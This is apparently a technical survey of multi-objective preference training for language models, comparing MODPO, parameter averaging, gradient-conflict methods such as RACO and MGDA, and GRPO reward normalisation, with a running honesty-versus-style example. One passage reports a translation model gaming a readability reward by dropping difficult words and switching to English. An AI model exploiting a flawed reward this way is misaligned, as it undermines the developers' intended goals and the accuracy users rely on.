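With equal weights and an honesty gap of −3, the quantity inside σ is 2m + 3. At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is about 0.05, compared with 0.69 for ordinary DPO. Because the polished answer scores so poorly on honesty, a style preference for it has only about a fifth of the effect on m that it would have in ordinary DPO. A style preference for the plain answer would move m in the opposite direction, with about 20 times the effect of a preference for the polished one. If 73% of style raters prefer the polished answer and 27% prefer the plain one, the two effects balance at m = −1, the same value the reward sum gives.

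This balance needs labels favouring each answer. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, point out that MODPO always trains the model towards the preferred answer in a labelled pair, however bad that answer is on the other objectives. A poor honesty score can weaken this effect to almost nothing but can't reverse it. If the paracetamol pair appears only once, with the polished answer preferred, that pair never moves the model towards the plain answer. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities and that there are enough of them. With one label per pair, the developer has to hope that similar pairs supply the missing labels.

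Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, using 10,000 examples and two existing reward models as stand-ins for human judges. MODPO consistently gave better trade-offs than a weighted sum of DPO losses, and did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summed rewards. The researchers attribute part of MODPO's advantage over the loss sum to learning one objective at a time, rather than learning from two noisy sets of labels at once. The averaging of probabilities could be another reason, but their experiment doesn't separate the two.

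They also trained models to answer questions from a Wikipedia passage, trading overall human preference against relevance, factuality or completeness. Giving more weight to factuality did not greatly reduce the overall preference score. However, the same reward models guided the training and scored the results, so the test could miss a policy that had learned to exploit their mistakes. MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per model on the first task and 9.4 on the second, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for reinforcement learning. As *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes, each new set of weights still needs its own policy, although the developer can reuse the reward models.

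### An auxiliary term for reading level

Badrinath and colleagues' own method goes back to adding losses, but puts a reward inside one of them:

L = L_pref − γ · E[ exp( (α/β) · A(x, y) ) · log π(y|x) ]

L_pref is any preference loss. A(x, y) is how far the auxiliary reward of answer y exceeds the amount expected for prompt x, α sets how sharply the method favours high-scoring answers, and γ is the weight on the second term. The second term trains the model to copy answers from the dataset, with more emphasis on those that score well. It doesn't compare answers in pairs, so it can make the model more likely to give an answer that the labeller rejected.

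One of Badrinath and colleagues' auxiliary rewards measures lexical style. It is 1 for text at or below a US fourth-grade reading level and 0 for text at ninth grade or above, falling linearly in between. They gave it a weight of 0.05 and gave 0.95 to avoiding toxic, obscene or threatening language. These weights only divide up the auxiliary reward, so the 0.05 means little without γ and α, which also affect how much reading level counts relative to the labellers' preferences.

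Averaged over five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, the method produced text at a grade level of 7.5, compared with 9.1 for its base method, KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad without needing pairs. The models were already at 7.6 after supervised fine-tuning, so the auxiliary term mostly stopped preference training from making the text harder to read. The data help explain this drift, since the preferred answer was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs.

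GPT-4 judged the new models' answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 32.3% of the time, compared with 20.2% for KTO and 29.4% for the models before preference training. The judging prompt covered helpfulness, safety and conciseness, so these results don't show whether simpler wording made the answers less accurate.

### Averaging the parameters

The last construction leaves the weighting until after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average them parameter by parameter:

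θ = Σ_k λ_k · θ_k

With two objectives, averaging model parameters takes two training runs. A developer can then try many values of λ without further training, test each averaged model on held-out prompts and keep the best. Weighting the rewards takes a new training run for every setting.

Averaging the parameters of two models can give a different result from training one model on the average of their rewards. For example, a model might have one parameter, with each reward falling with the square of the distance from its own best value, and the style reward falling four times as steeply as the honesty reward. With equal weights, the sum of the rewards is highest 80% of the way from the honesty model to the style model, while an equal average of the two models lies halfway. Setting λ to 0.8 for the style model would match the reward sum in this case. With billions of parameters, the steepness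 differs from one direction to another, and there may be no single λ that matches it in all of them.

The method also relies on a property called linear mode connectivity, which Rame and colleagues define for several rewards as

R_k( Σ_i λ_i · θ_i ) ≥ Σ_i λ_i · R_k(θ_i)

R_k(θ) is the average score on reward k of a model with parameters θ. Under the condition, the averaged model's score on every reward is at least the average of the separate models' scores. This is not guaranteed, since averaging two networks could produce one that performs neither network's task. The condition tends to hold when the models start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it, and it fails when they are trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues' proof that averaging comes close to the best available trade-offs covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

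Their experiments with LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, included a test on summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Summing rewards did slightly better on news articles, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging parameters. On Reddit posts, averaging parameters was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

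Zhou and colleagues had less success with averaging. They trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness models with DPO and averaged them, but the results were consistently worse than MODPO's. The two studies used different training methods and objectives, and neither tried averaging a style model with an honesty model. A developer who does try it can measure how much factual accuracy is lost at each value of λ as the style model's share increases, before paying for a full training run at a chosen setting.

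## What a weight does to a single training step

Training on a weighted sum of losses applies the weights at every step, often thousands of times in a run. Each step changes the parameters only slightly, so we can use simple geometry to tell whether it lowers or raises each loss.

Gradients scale and add in the same way as losses, so the gradient of L = Σ_k w_k · L_k is, as noted earlier, the same weighted sum of the separate gradients:

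g = Σ_k w_k · g_k

where g_k is the gradient of L_k on its own. Training moves the parameters from θ to θ − η · g. If the step is small, the loss for objective i changes by about

−η · (g_i · g) = −η · Σ_k w_k · (g_i · g_k)

The dot product g_i · g_k is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees and negative when it is above. The loss for objective i falls only if g_i · g, the weighted sum of these dot products, is positive. The weight on objective i directly scales only one term of that sum, and the other terms can outweigh it.

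### A helpfulness gradient and a style gradient

Suppose the helpfulness gradient g_h has length 1, the style gradient g_s has length 4, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so g_h · g_s is −2. With a weight of w on style and 1 − w on helpfulness,

g_h · g = (1 − w) · 1 + w · (−2) = 1 − 3w

g_s · g = (1 − w) · (−2) + w · 16 = 18w − 2

Helpfulness stops improving when the style weight reaches one third, and gets worse above that. Style gets worse if its weight is below one ninth. With equal weights and a learning rate of 0.01, the style loss falls by about 0.07 and the helpfulness loss rises by about 0.005. Equal weights therefore make the model less helpful here, even though a developer might think of them as neutral.

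The lengths of the gradients matter as much as the angle between them. If the style gradient also had length 1, a step would improve helpfulness at any style weight below two thirds. Differences in gradient length are one reason an objective's effective weight can differ from its nominal weight.

In real training, developers estimate gradients from small batches, so the angle varies from step to step. Most also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to that parameter's recent gradients, so the parameters don't move exactly along g.

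### Gradient conflict and Pareto-critical points

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their dot product is negative. When they conflict, the step that most improves one objective makes the other worse. When they don't, a small step on the weighted sum of the losses raises neither loss, whatever the positive weights.

A single step can improve both objectives even when they conflict. In the example, any style weight between one ninth and one third does this. Such a step exists except at a Pareto-critical point, which Chen and colleagues define as a set of parameters from which no direction lowers every loss at once. Equivalently, some set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 makes the combined gradient zero. With two objectives, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

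A Pareto-critical model can still be a poor one, because the definition covers only small steps, and a very different set of parameters might be better on every objective. Training on a plain weighted sum also reaches a Pareto-critical point, by definition, when it settles where the combined gradient is zero. So a proof that some other method reaches such a point doesn't show that the method is better than the plain sum.

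The paracetamol pair with opposite labels is an extreme case. Both losses depend only on m, the margin in favour of the polished answer, and one falls whenever the other rises. The pair on its own is therefore Pareto-critical at every value of m. No way of combining its gradients lowers both losses, so any improvement has to come from other examples.

### MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad

Several methods compute a separate gradient for each objective and aim to combine them better. One is the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) brought to neural networks. At every step, MGDA finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If that length is zero, the model is at a Pareto-critical point. Otherwise, a small step against the combined gradient lowers every loss.

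In the example, the combined gradient is shortest when style has a weight of one seventh. Both dot products are then 4/7, so the two losses fall at the same rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA equalises the rates in this way for all objectives with weights strictly between 0 and 1, which they consider a weakness. If helpfulness were nearly finished and its gradient shrank to a length of 0.1, the shared rate would fall from 0.57 to about 0.007, and style would almost stop improving however far it had to go. MGDA also ignores the developer's own weights. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) adds that the basic version gives biased weights, and therefore a biased direction, when it works from small batches.

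PCGrad, the method in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, leaves gradients alone unless they conflict. When they do, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_h′ = g_h − ( g_h · g_s / |g_s|² ) · g_s

In the example, g_h′ is g_h + g_s/8, which is at right angles to the style gradient and so no longer works against it. The same operation turns g_s into g_s + 2g_h. PCGrad then adds the two corrected gradients. With three or more objectives, it makes the corrections in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad optimises no clear quantity at each step, and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses.

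That paper's own method, CAGrad, starts from the average gradient g₀ and allows a limited correction. Among all directions d within a distance c · |g₀| of g₀, it takes the one that most improves whichever objective improves least:

maximise over d the smallest of g_1 · d, …, g_m · d, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c · |g₀|

The constant c lies between 0 and 1, and at c = 0 nothing changes. The table shows the result of applying each method to the example. Improvements are per unit of learning rate, and PCGrad's step is halved to make it comparable with weights of 0.5.

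| Method | Style's share of the weights | Improvement in helpfulness | Improvement in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, equal weights | 0.50 | −0.50 | 7.0 |
| MGDA | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PCGrad | 0.27 | 0.38 | 6.0 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 5.6 |

All three methods make the step improve helpfulness instead of reducing it, and PCGrad and CAGrad give up fairly little style to do so. But each step points in the same direction as a plain weighted sum with the style weight shown. For example, setting the style weight to 0.27 would have given a step in PCGrad's direction. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, the methods find such a weight automatically and change it as the gradients change.

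### RACO

In RACO, published in February 2026, Chen and colleagues apply CAGrad to DPO losses, with one loss for each objective. They replace the average gradient with the gradient weighted as the user asked, so g₀ = Σ_k w_k · g_k. The step is then

d = g₀ + c · |g₀| · G / |G|, where G = Σ_k p_k · g_k

The correction weights p_k come from solving CAGrad's optimization problem, and the solution can put most of the correction on an objective the user hardly cares about. RACO therefore caps each p_k at the user's weight w_k before forming G. In a small example from the paper, the user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and CAGrad gives correction weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The cap reduces the first to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.31.

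RACO rescales G to a fixed length after applying the cap, so the cap has no effect when the whole correction comes from one objective, as in the helpfulness example. RACO also doesn't guarantee that both objectives improve. If the user gives style a weight of 0.8 in that example and c is 0.4, the helpfulness loss still rises, but only about a ninth as fast as under the plain sum.

Chen and colleagues ran their small example for 100 steps. The low-priority loss rose from 1.41 to 2.87 under plain gradient descent, 2.19 under RACO and 1.77 under CAGrad. The high-priority loss fell from 0.41 to 0.06, 0.12 and 0.19 respectively. Plain descent ended with the lowest weighted total, as expected, since it minimises that total. RACO was ahead after one step, but its correction pointed almost the same way as g₀, which also made its step longer. A higher learning rate would have given plain descent some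 of the same advantage.

They also prove that RACO can settle only where the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero. Plain descent on that loss settles at the same kind of point. A neural network can have many such points, so RACO might reach a better one or make better progress before training stops, but experiments would have to show this because the proof doesn't.

The main test used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had labelled the better summary in each pair, and the researchers counted the shorter one as more concise. In 60% of pairs, the better summary was the longer one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with five different weightings, and compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, whose weights change during training. On 2,000 held-out pairs, they measured how strongly each model favoured the better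 summary and the shorter one. With unequal weights, the weighted sum and AMoPO generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. For Llama at a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

Another test measured the trade-off between summary quality and faithfulness. This is closer to the conflict between polish and accuracy, because a smoother summary may add inferences that the post doesn't support. RACO again gave better trade-offs on both models, especially with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The scores came from two automatic judges built on GPT-2 and BART, small models from 2019, so the judges may have missed some invented details.

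In the safety experiment, Chen and colleagues trained four models on BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GPT-5.1 then compared the models' answers and was told to put harmlessness first. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which RACO beat the plain weighted sum.

| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemma3-4B-Instruct | Gemma3-4B-Base |
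|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 59.0 |
| 0.8 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 70.5 |

RACO did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, and in eight of twelve against AMoPO. The percentages all fit a test of 83 prompts with ties counted as half. If that number is right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, and only three of the twelve results in the table are clearly above 50%. The overall pattern still favours RACO, but the table is weak evidence about any particular model and weight.

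### GAPO, PAMA and MGDA-Decoupled

Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, counters MGDA's bias towards short gradients by rescaling all the gradients before searching for weights. In the simplest version, every gradient gets length 1. A variant, P-GAPO, skips the search and applies the user's weights to the rescaled gradients. In the helpfulness example, P-GAPO would improve both objectives at any style weight between one third and two thirds, including equal weights. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness, using only the last layer's gradients to save memory. On one dataset, the average of the two scores was 7.70 for GAPO and 6.64 for MGDA.

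*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids computing separate gradients for each objective. Its method, PAMA, sets negative advantages to zero and then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of advantages as close to zero as possible, which takes almost no computing. This rule reinforces a single answer only if it scores better than expected on every objective. A polished answer with a wrong dose would be neither reinforced nor penalized. In a test on film reviews, PAMA was better at raising sentiment and length together than both a fixed weighted sum and a form of MGDA that needs less computing than the original, though the model was the 125-million-parameter GPT-2.

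Chen and colleagues ran a form of CAGrad on all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, using eight GPUs. He and Maghsudi had earlier described MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad as computationally infeasible for large language models, which was too pessimistic, at least for models of moderate size.

In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) modify MGDA for DPO. They divide each gradient by the current value of its loss, find MGDA's weights for these rescaled gradients, and apply the weights to the original gradients. An objective gets more weight when its gradient is small relative to its loss, which suggests that it still has much room to improve. However, this change removes MGDA's guarantee that every loss falls. If the helpfulness loss is 0.2 and the style loss is 0.8 in the helpfulness example, both rescaled gradients have length 5, so the weights are equal and helpfulness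 gets worse. The problem should be small when the losses are similar, as they are early in DPO training.

The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback's four objectives, with about 49,000 prompts for training and 15,000 for testing. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the highest-scoring answer in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Objective | Gemma-2-2b, before | Equal-weight sum | MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Equal-weight sum | MGDA-Decoupled |
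|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 | −57.4 | −53.4 | −52.0 |
| Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | −45.2 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 | −61.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 | −54.9 | −51.7 | −51.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat the equal-weight sum on every objective with both models, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. On the Qwen model, a version of MGDA with all gradients scaled to length 1, as in GAPO, did better than MGDA-Decoupled on every objective except instruction-following.

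Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested statistical significance only against the starting model. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled's 2.3-point gain in overall quality was significant, but another method's gain of about 1.5 points was not. The 1.2-point gap between MGDA-Decoupled and the equal-weight sum could easily be noise. The researchers suggest that the four objectives may not conflict much, because they share the same answers and some of them, such as honesty and truthfulness, overlap. UltraFeedback is therefore a poor dataset in which to look for large benefits.

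### The case for a well-tuned plain sum

Similar methods were already popular for training one network on several tasks, such as translating into two languages. In 2022 two groups argued that the methods' reported gains came largely from comparisons with weak baselines.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that any model that minimises a weighted sum of losses with positive weights is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model is better on one loss without being worse on another. If the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal model can also be reached by some choice of weights, so no method can beat a plain weighted sum with well-chosen weights and enough training. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the group ran experiments.

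Researchers trained translation models from English into French and Chinese because they expected the two tasks to interfere with each other. For the plain sum of the losses, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They then trained models with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods, and tuned the learning rate for all of them. Every method's results fell on the trade-off curve from the plain sum. In most runs, the weights that the methods set barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed sums. With French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a plain sum with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 beat all of them on test data.

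Xin and colleagues also measured how much careless tuning could distort a comparison. They simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of the first learning rate as with the random seed. So if the learning rates were spaced this widely, repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show that a small gain is real.

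Computing separate gradients also slows training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When the group used that time instead for a network four times as deep, trained with a plain sum, results improved at every point on the curve.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, kept all the weights equal and added standard measures against overfitting, such as stopping early or randomly switching off parts of the network during training. No specialised method consistently beat this simple sum on the image-recognition and reinforcement-learning tasks they tried. They argue that the specialised methods mostly work by reducing overfitting, which a developer can do with less computation.

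These results don't automatically transfer to style and honesty. The translation models were small, with at most 187 million parameters, and each example belonged to one language, a cue that is missing when style and honesty labels apply to the same answer. Preference training also usually stops long before the losses reach their minimum, so we can learn little about it from the theory of fully trained models. But the point about tuning applies to any comparison between a new method and a plain sum.

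Among the language-model papers, Chen and colleagues come closest to that standard, since they trained every method with the same five weightings and compared whole trade-off curves. They also tuned RACO's constant c for each family of models, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, but report no matching search over the learning rate or β for the plain sum. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used only equal weights for their sum, as a neutral baseline, and report no search for better ones. Their learning rate is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 5 × 10⁻⁷ in one place and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in another. GAPO's main comparison includes MGDA and Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm, but no fixed weighted sum.

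None of these three papers shows that its method beats a plain sum tuned as carefully as Xin and colleagues tuned theirs. The evidence for a real advantage is strongest for RACO, because a sweep of weights didn't close the gap, but a separate search over learning rates might narrow it. Tuning a plain sum takes several runs, and a developer who can do only one may reasonably prefer a method that adjusts the weights during training. At the speeds Xin and colleagues measured, though, five runs of a plain sum with different weights take about as long as two runs with separate gradients. RACO also needs tuning, since the developer still has to choose the weights and c.

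## Why the weight that acts differs from the weight written down

A developer who weights honesty at 0.7 and style at 0.3 has set the nominal weights. The effective weights describe how much each objective influences the update, and style can have the larger one. One cause is the difference in gradient length described earlier. When the developer adds rewards instead of losses, the effective weights also depend on how much each reward still varies and how closely the rewards are correlated.

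### Scale and spread

If a developer scores style from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 and keeps its weight the same, the effect is the same as multiplying the weight by ten. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

A reward affects the update only through differences within the group of answers, so the range of a score can be a misleading guide to its influence. An honesty score from 0 to 10 that puts every answer between 8.0 and 8.2 has less influence than a style score from 0 to 1 that runs from 0.2 to 0.9.

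Suppose honesty has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within the group, while style has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. Their contributions are

honesty: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

style: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

Style accounts for 63% of the total. To get an actual ratio of 7 to 3 in favour of honesty, the developer would have to set the weights to about 0.90 for honesty and 0.10 for style.

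Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage in a large group. With the weights already multiplied into the rewards, it is

corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + c_i) / (σ_i · σ)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and c_i is the sum of the covariances of reward i with the other rewards. If honesty and style are uncorrelated, the formula gives 0.50 for honesty and 0.86 for style. If polished answers tend to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.5, the value for honesty drops to 0.10, while the value for style drops only to 0.81. When the correlation is below about −0.58, the value for honesty is negative, so GRPO tends to reinforce the less honest answers even though honesty has the larger nominal weight.

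Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a reward for readability, which is closer to prose style than most rewards studied. They trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, scoring each translation for accuracy and readability. In the run they plotted, the readability scores consistently varied more than the accuracy scores. They compared GRPO with their own method, MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group, then adds the results with equal weights.

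| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | MO-GRPO | Readability before | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina 3B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

With GRPO, readability rose and accuracy fell in all three models. Llama avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote in English, which earned very high readability scores. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of its translations that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut the share under GRPO to 1.2%, and a judge model then rated GRPO's translations nearly as highly as MO-GRPO's. Much of the damage therefore came from a flaw in the readability reward, which GRPO gave the model a strong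 incentive to exploit.

Balancing the rewards can also leave a model almost unchanged. In another test, one reward was the score from a general preference model, which tends to give long answers higher scores, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely moved either score, while GRPO raised the preference score and lowered the length score.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured the imbalance in the gradient. They rewarded a model for agreement among its sampled answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for confidence in its own words, on a different scale. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward affected the gradient about ten times as much as the agreement reward did.

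### Different answers with the same advantage

GRPO also loses information, because it adds the rewards before it normalises them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, take a case with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer totals 0 and the other totals 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer totals 2, the advantages are exactly the same, although it has now met both goals. (They use the version of the standard deviation that divides by G − 1. Dividing by G, as in the earlier GRPO example, gives −1 and +1.)

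The total reward also doesn't show which goal an answer met. The table shows four answers to the paracetamol question, with equally weighted rewards for giving the correct limit and for polish. The last column shows the sum of the two rewards after normalising each separately.

| Answer | Correct limit | Polish | GRPO advantage | Rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt, says eight | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
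| Polished, says twelve | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Polished, also says twelve | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Curt, says twelve | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO reinforces the curt correct answer and the polished wrong ones equally, because each answer's scores add up to 1. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give them different totals, but with finer-grained scores, many other combinations of scores would still have equal totals.

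### Normalising each reward first

Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which NVIDIA researchers published in January 2026, moves the normalisation to an earlier step:

A_i = Σ_k w_k · ( r_k,i − mean(r_k) ) / std(r_k)

Here r_k,i is the score of answer i on reward k, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the answers to the same prompt. GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. MO-GRPO had already normalised each reward over the answers to the same prompt, but it didn't normalise the sums across the batch.

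Normalising separately doesn't always favour the better answer. The curt correct answer comes out ahead in the table because correctness varies slightly less than polish in that group. If two answers had been curt and correct, one polished and wrong, and one curt and wrong, the polished wrong answer would have had the largest advantage. Separate normalisation can also lose information. If three answers receive (1, 1, 0) for one reward and (0, 0, 1) for the other, the normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when weighted equally. GRPO also gives these answers equal totals, though Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO preserves the difference.

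Their experiments nevertheless favoured GDPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on tool calling, in which a model picks a software function and fills in its inputs, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, the model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a version of GRPO that skipped the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

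They also trained three models to solve mathematical problems correctly within 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages for AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

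Both methods made the answers much shorter and less accurate on this test, but GDPO lost less accuracy. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO always produced fewer overlong answers and was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons. On coding tasks with two rewards, it raised the share of test cases passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal and GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

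Other researchers have found smaller benefits or none. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models on seven rewards and averaged each model's scores on four tests. GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO on three models and 1.6 points higher on the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training logs, lists four attempts to normalise rewards separately, none of which beat the existing method. One ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the four attempts are weak evidence against separate normalisation. *What Broke & Why* concludes that secondary rewards should be given only when the answer is correct.

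Most of these tests provide little evidence about prose. A program can check format or length exactly, and a model can fully meet the requirement, but a judge's scores for style are noisy and can usually go higher. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing prose by training models to describe images. One reward measured how many of a caption's claims the image supported, another coverage, and a third clarity, fluency and coherence.

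In one captioning experiment, normalising each reward separately reportedly worked better than GRPO. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B model improved from 46.0 to 53.4 on a test of correctness and completeness, and from 13.7 to 28.5 on a test that tends to favour fluent captions. These gains also depend on the choice of rewards and a rule about length, so they don't isolate the effect of normalisation. Captions are easier to check than medical advice, because the judge can look at the image.

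Comparisons like these can be meaningless if a developer mistakenly puts all the rewards into a single function that returns their weighted sum. The training program then receives only one reward, so GDPO cannot normalise the original rewards separately.

### A different exchange rate for each prompt

In the worked example, GDPO makes the contributions of honesty and style 0.7 and 0.3, as the developer wrote. It does this by changing the value of a point. Olaleye, Meribe and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that if the standard deviations are treated as fixed, GDPO gives each raw reward on prompt x a weight of

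w_k / σ_k(x)

where σ_k(x) is the standard deviation of reward k among the answers to that prompt. One point of honesty is then worth 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and one point of style 0.3/2 = 0.15. On another prompt the honesty scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.05, which would make a point of honesty worth 14. A trivial difference between answers there could affect the model as much as a dangerous error elsewhere.

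Small differences are also more likely to be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's division by the standard deviation puts a lower limit on the noise in the gradient, and that this limit grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the limit, other things being equal. GDPO divides each reward separately in the same way, so one nearly constant reward could add a lot of noise.

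The length reward in Olaleye and colleagues' experiments may be an example. Among answers with at least a partly correct tool call, it ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76. When all the answers to a prompt fell into this group, GDPO stretched these small differences to the same spread as any other reward. The researchers suggest that this made GDPO learn from noise, but they didn't test it.

This matters less for rewards that are only 0 or 1. In a group of four answers, the standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four scores are the same, so the value of each point hardly changes. Decimal scores from a style judge can have much smaller standard deviations, so GDPO may change the value of a style point far more than it changed that of a format point in the published tests. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as a form of implicit weighting and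 argues that conflicting preferences can still interfere with one another.

### When a reward stops varying

If every answer to a prompt gets the same style score, honesty alone determines the advantage, whatever the weight on style. This is called reward saturation when all the answers get full marks, but it also happens when they all get zero. In an early mathematics run, Olaleye and colleagues mistakenly checked the answers for the JSON data format. No answer passed, so the format reward never affected training.

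Saturation can be temporary. If the policy later starts to write worse, its style scores will vary again and the style reward will affect training again.

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell for a time. To prioritise correctness in the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers then lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and clearly increased only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. Their explanation is that length is the easier reward, and a model tends to maximise the easier reward first.

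Normalisation may also be part of the explanation. Suppose one of 16 answers is too long, and half of the 16 are correct. After normalisation, the long answer gets −3.87 for length, and each correct answer gets +1 for correctness. If the long answer is correct, its total is about −0.9 with a length weight of 0.5, so training still discourages it. With a length weight of 0.25, its total is close to zero. A developer who slightly lowers the weight on a nearly saturated reward for tone may likewise see no change in tone.

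### Correlated rewards and WAS-PO

Rewards that rise and fall together add to each other's influence, even when they have the same spread. After normalisation, the covariance between honesty and the weighted sum is w_honest + ρ · w_style, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. With weights of 0.7 for honesty and 0.3 for style and a correlation of 0.6, the covariance with the sum is 0.88 for honesty and 0.72 for style.

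Olaleye and colleagues describe the effect by splitting the normalised rewards into uncorrelated components, each of which stays as close as possible to one of the original rewards. An ordinary weighted sum applies these weights to the components:

w_eff = C^(1/2) · w

C is the table of correlations between the rewards, and C^(1/2) is its matrix square root. In the example, the weights 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.76 and 0.51, a ratio of 60 to 40 instead of 70 to 30.

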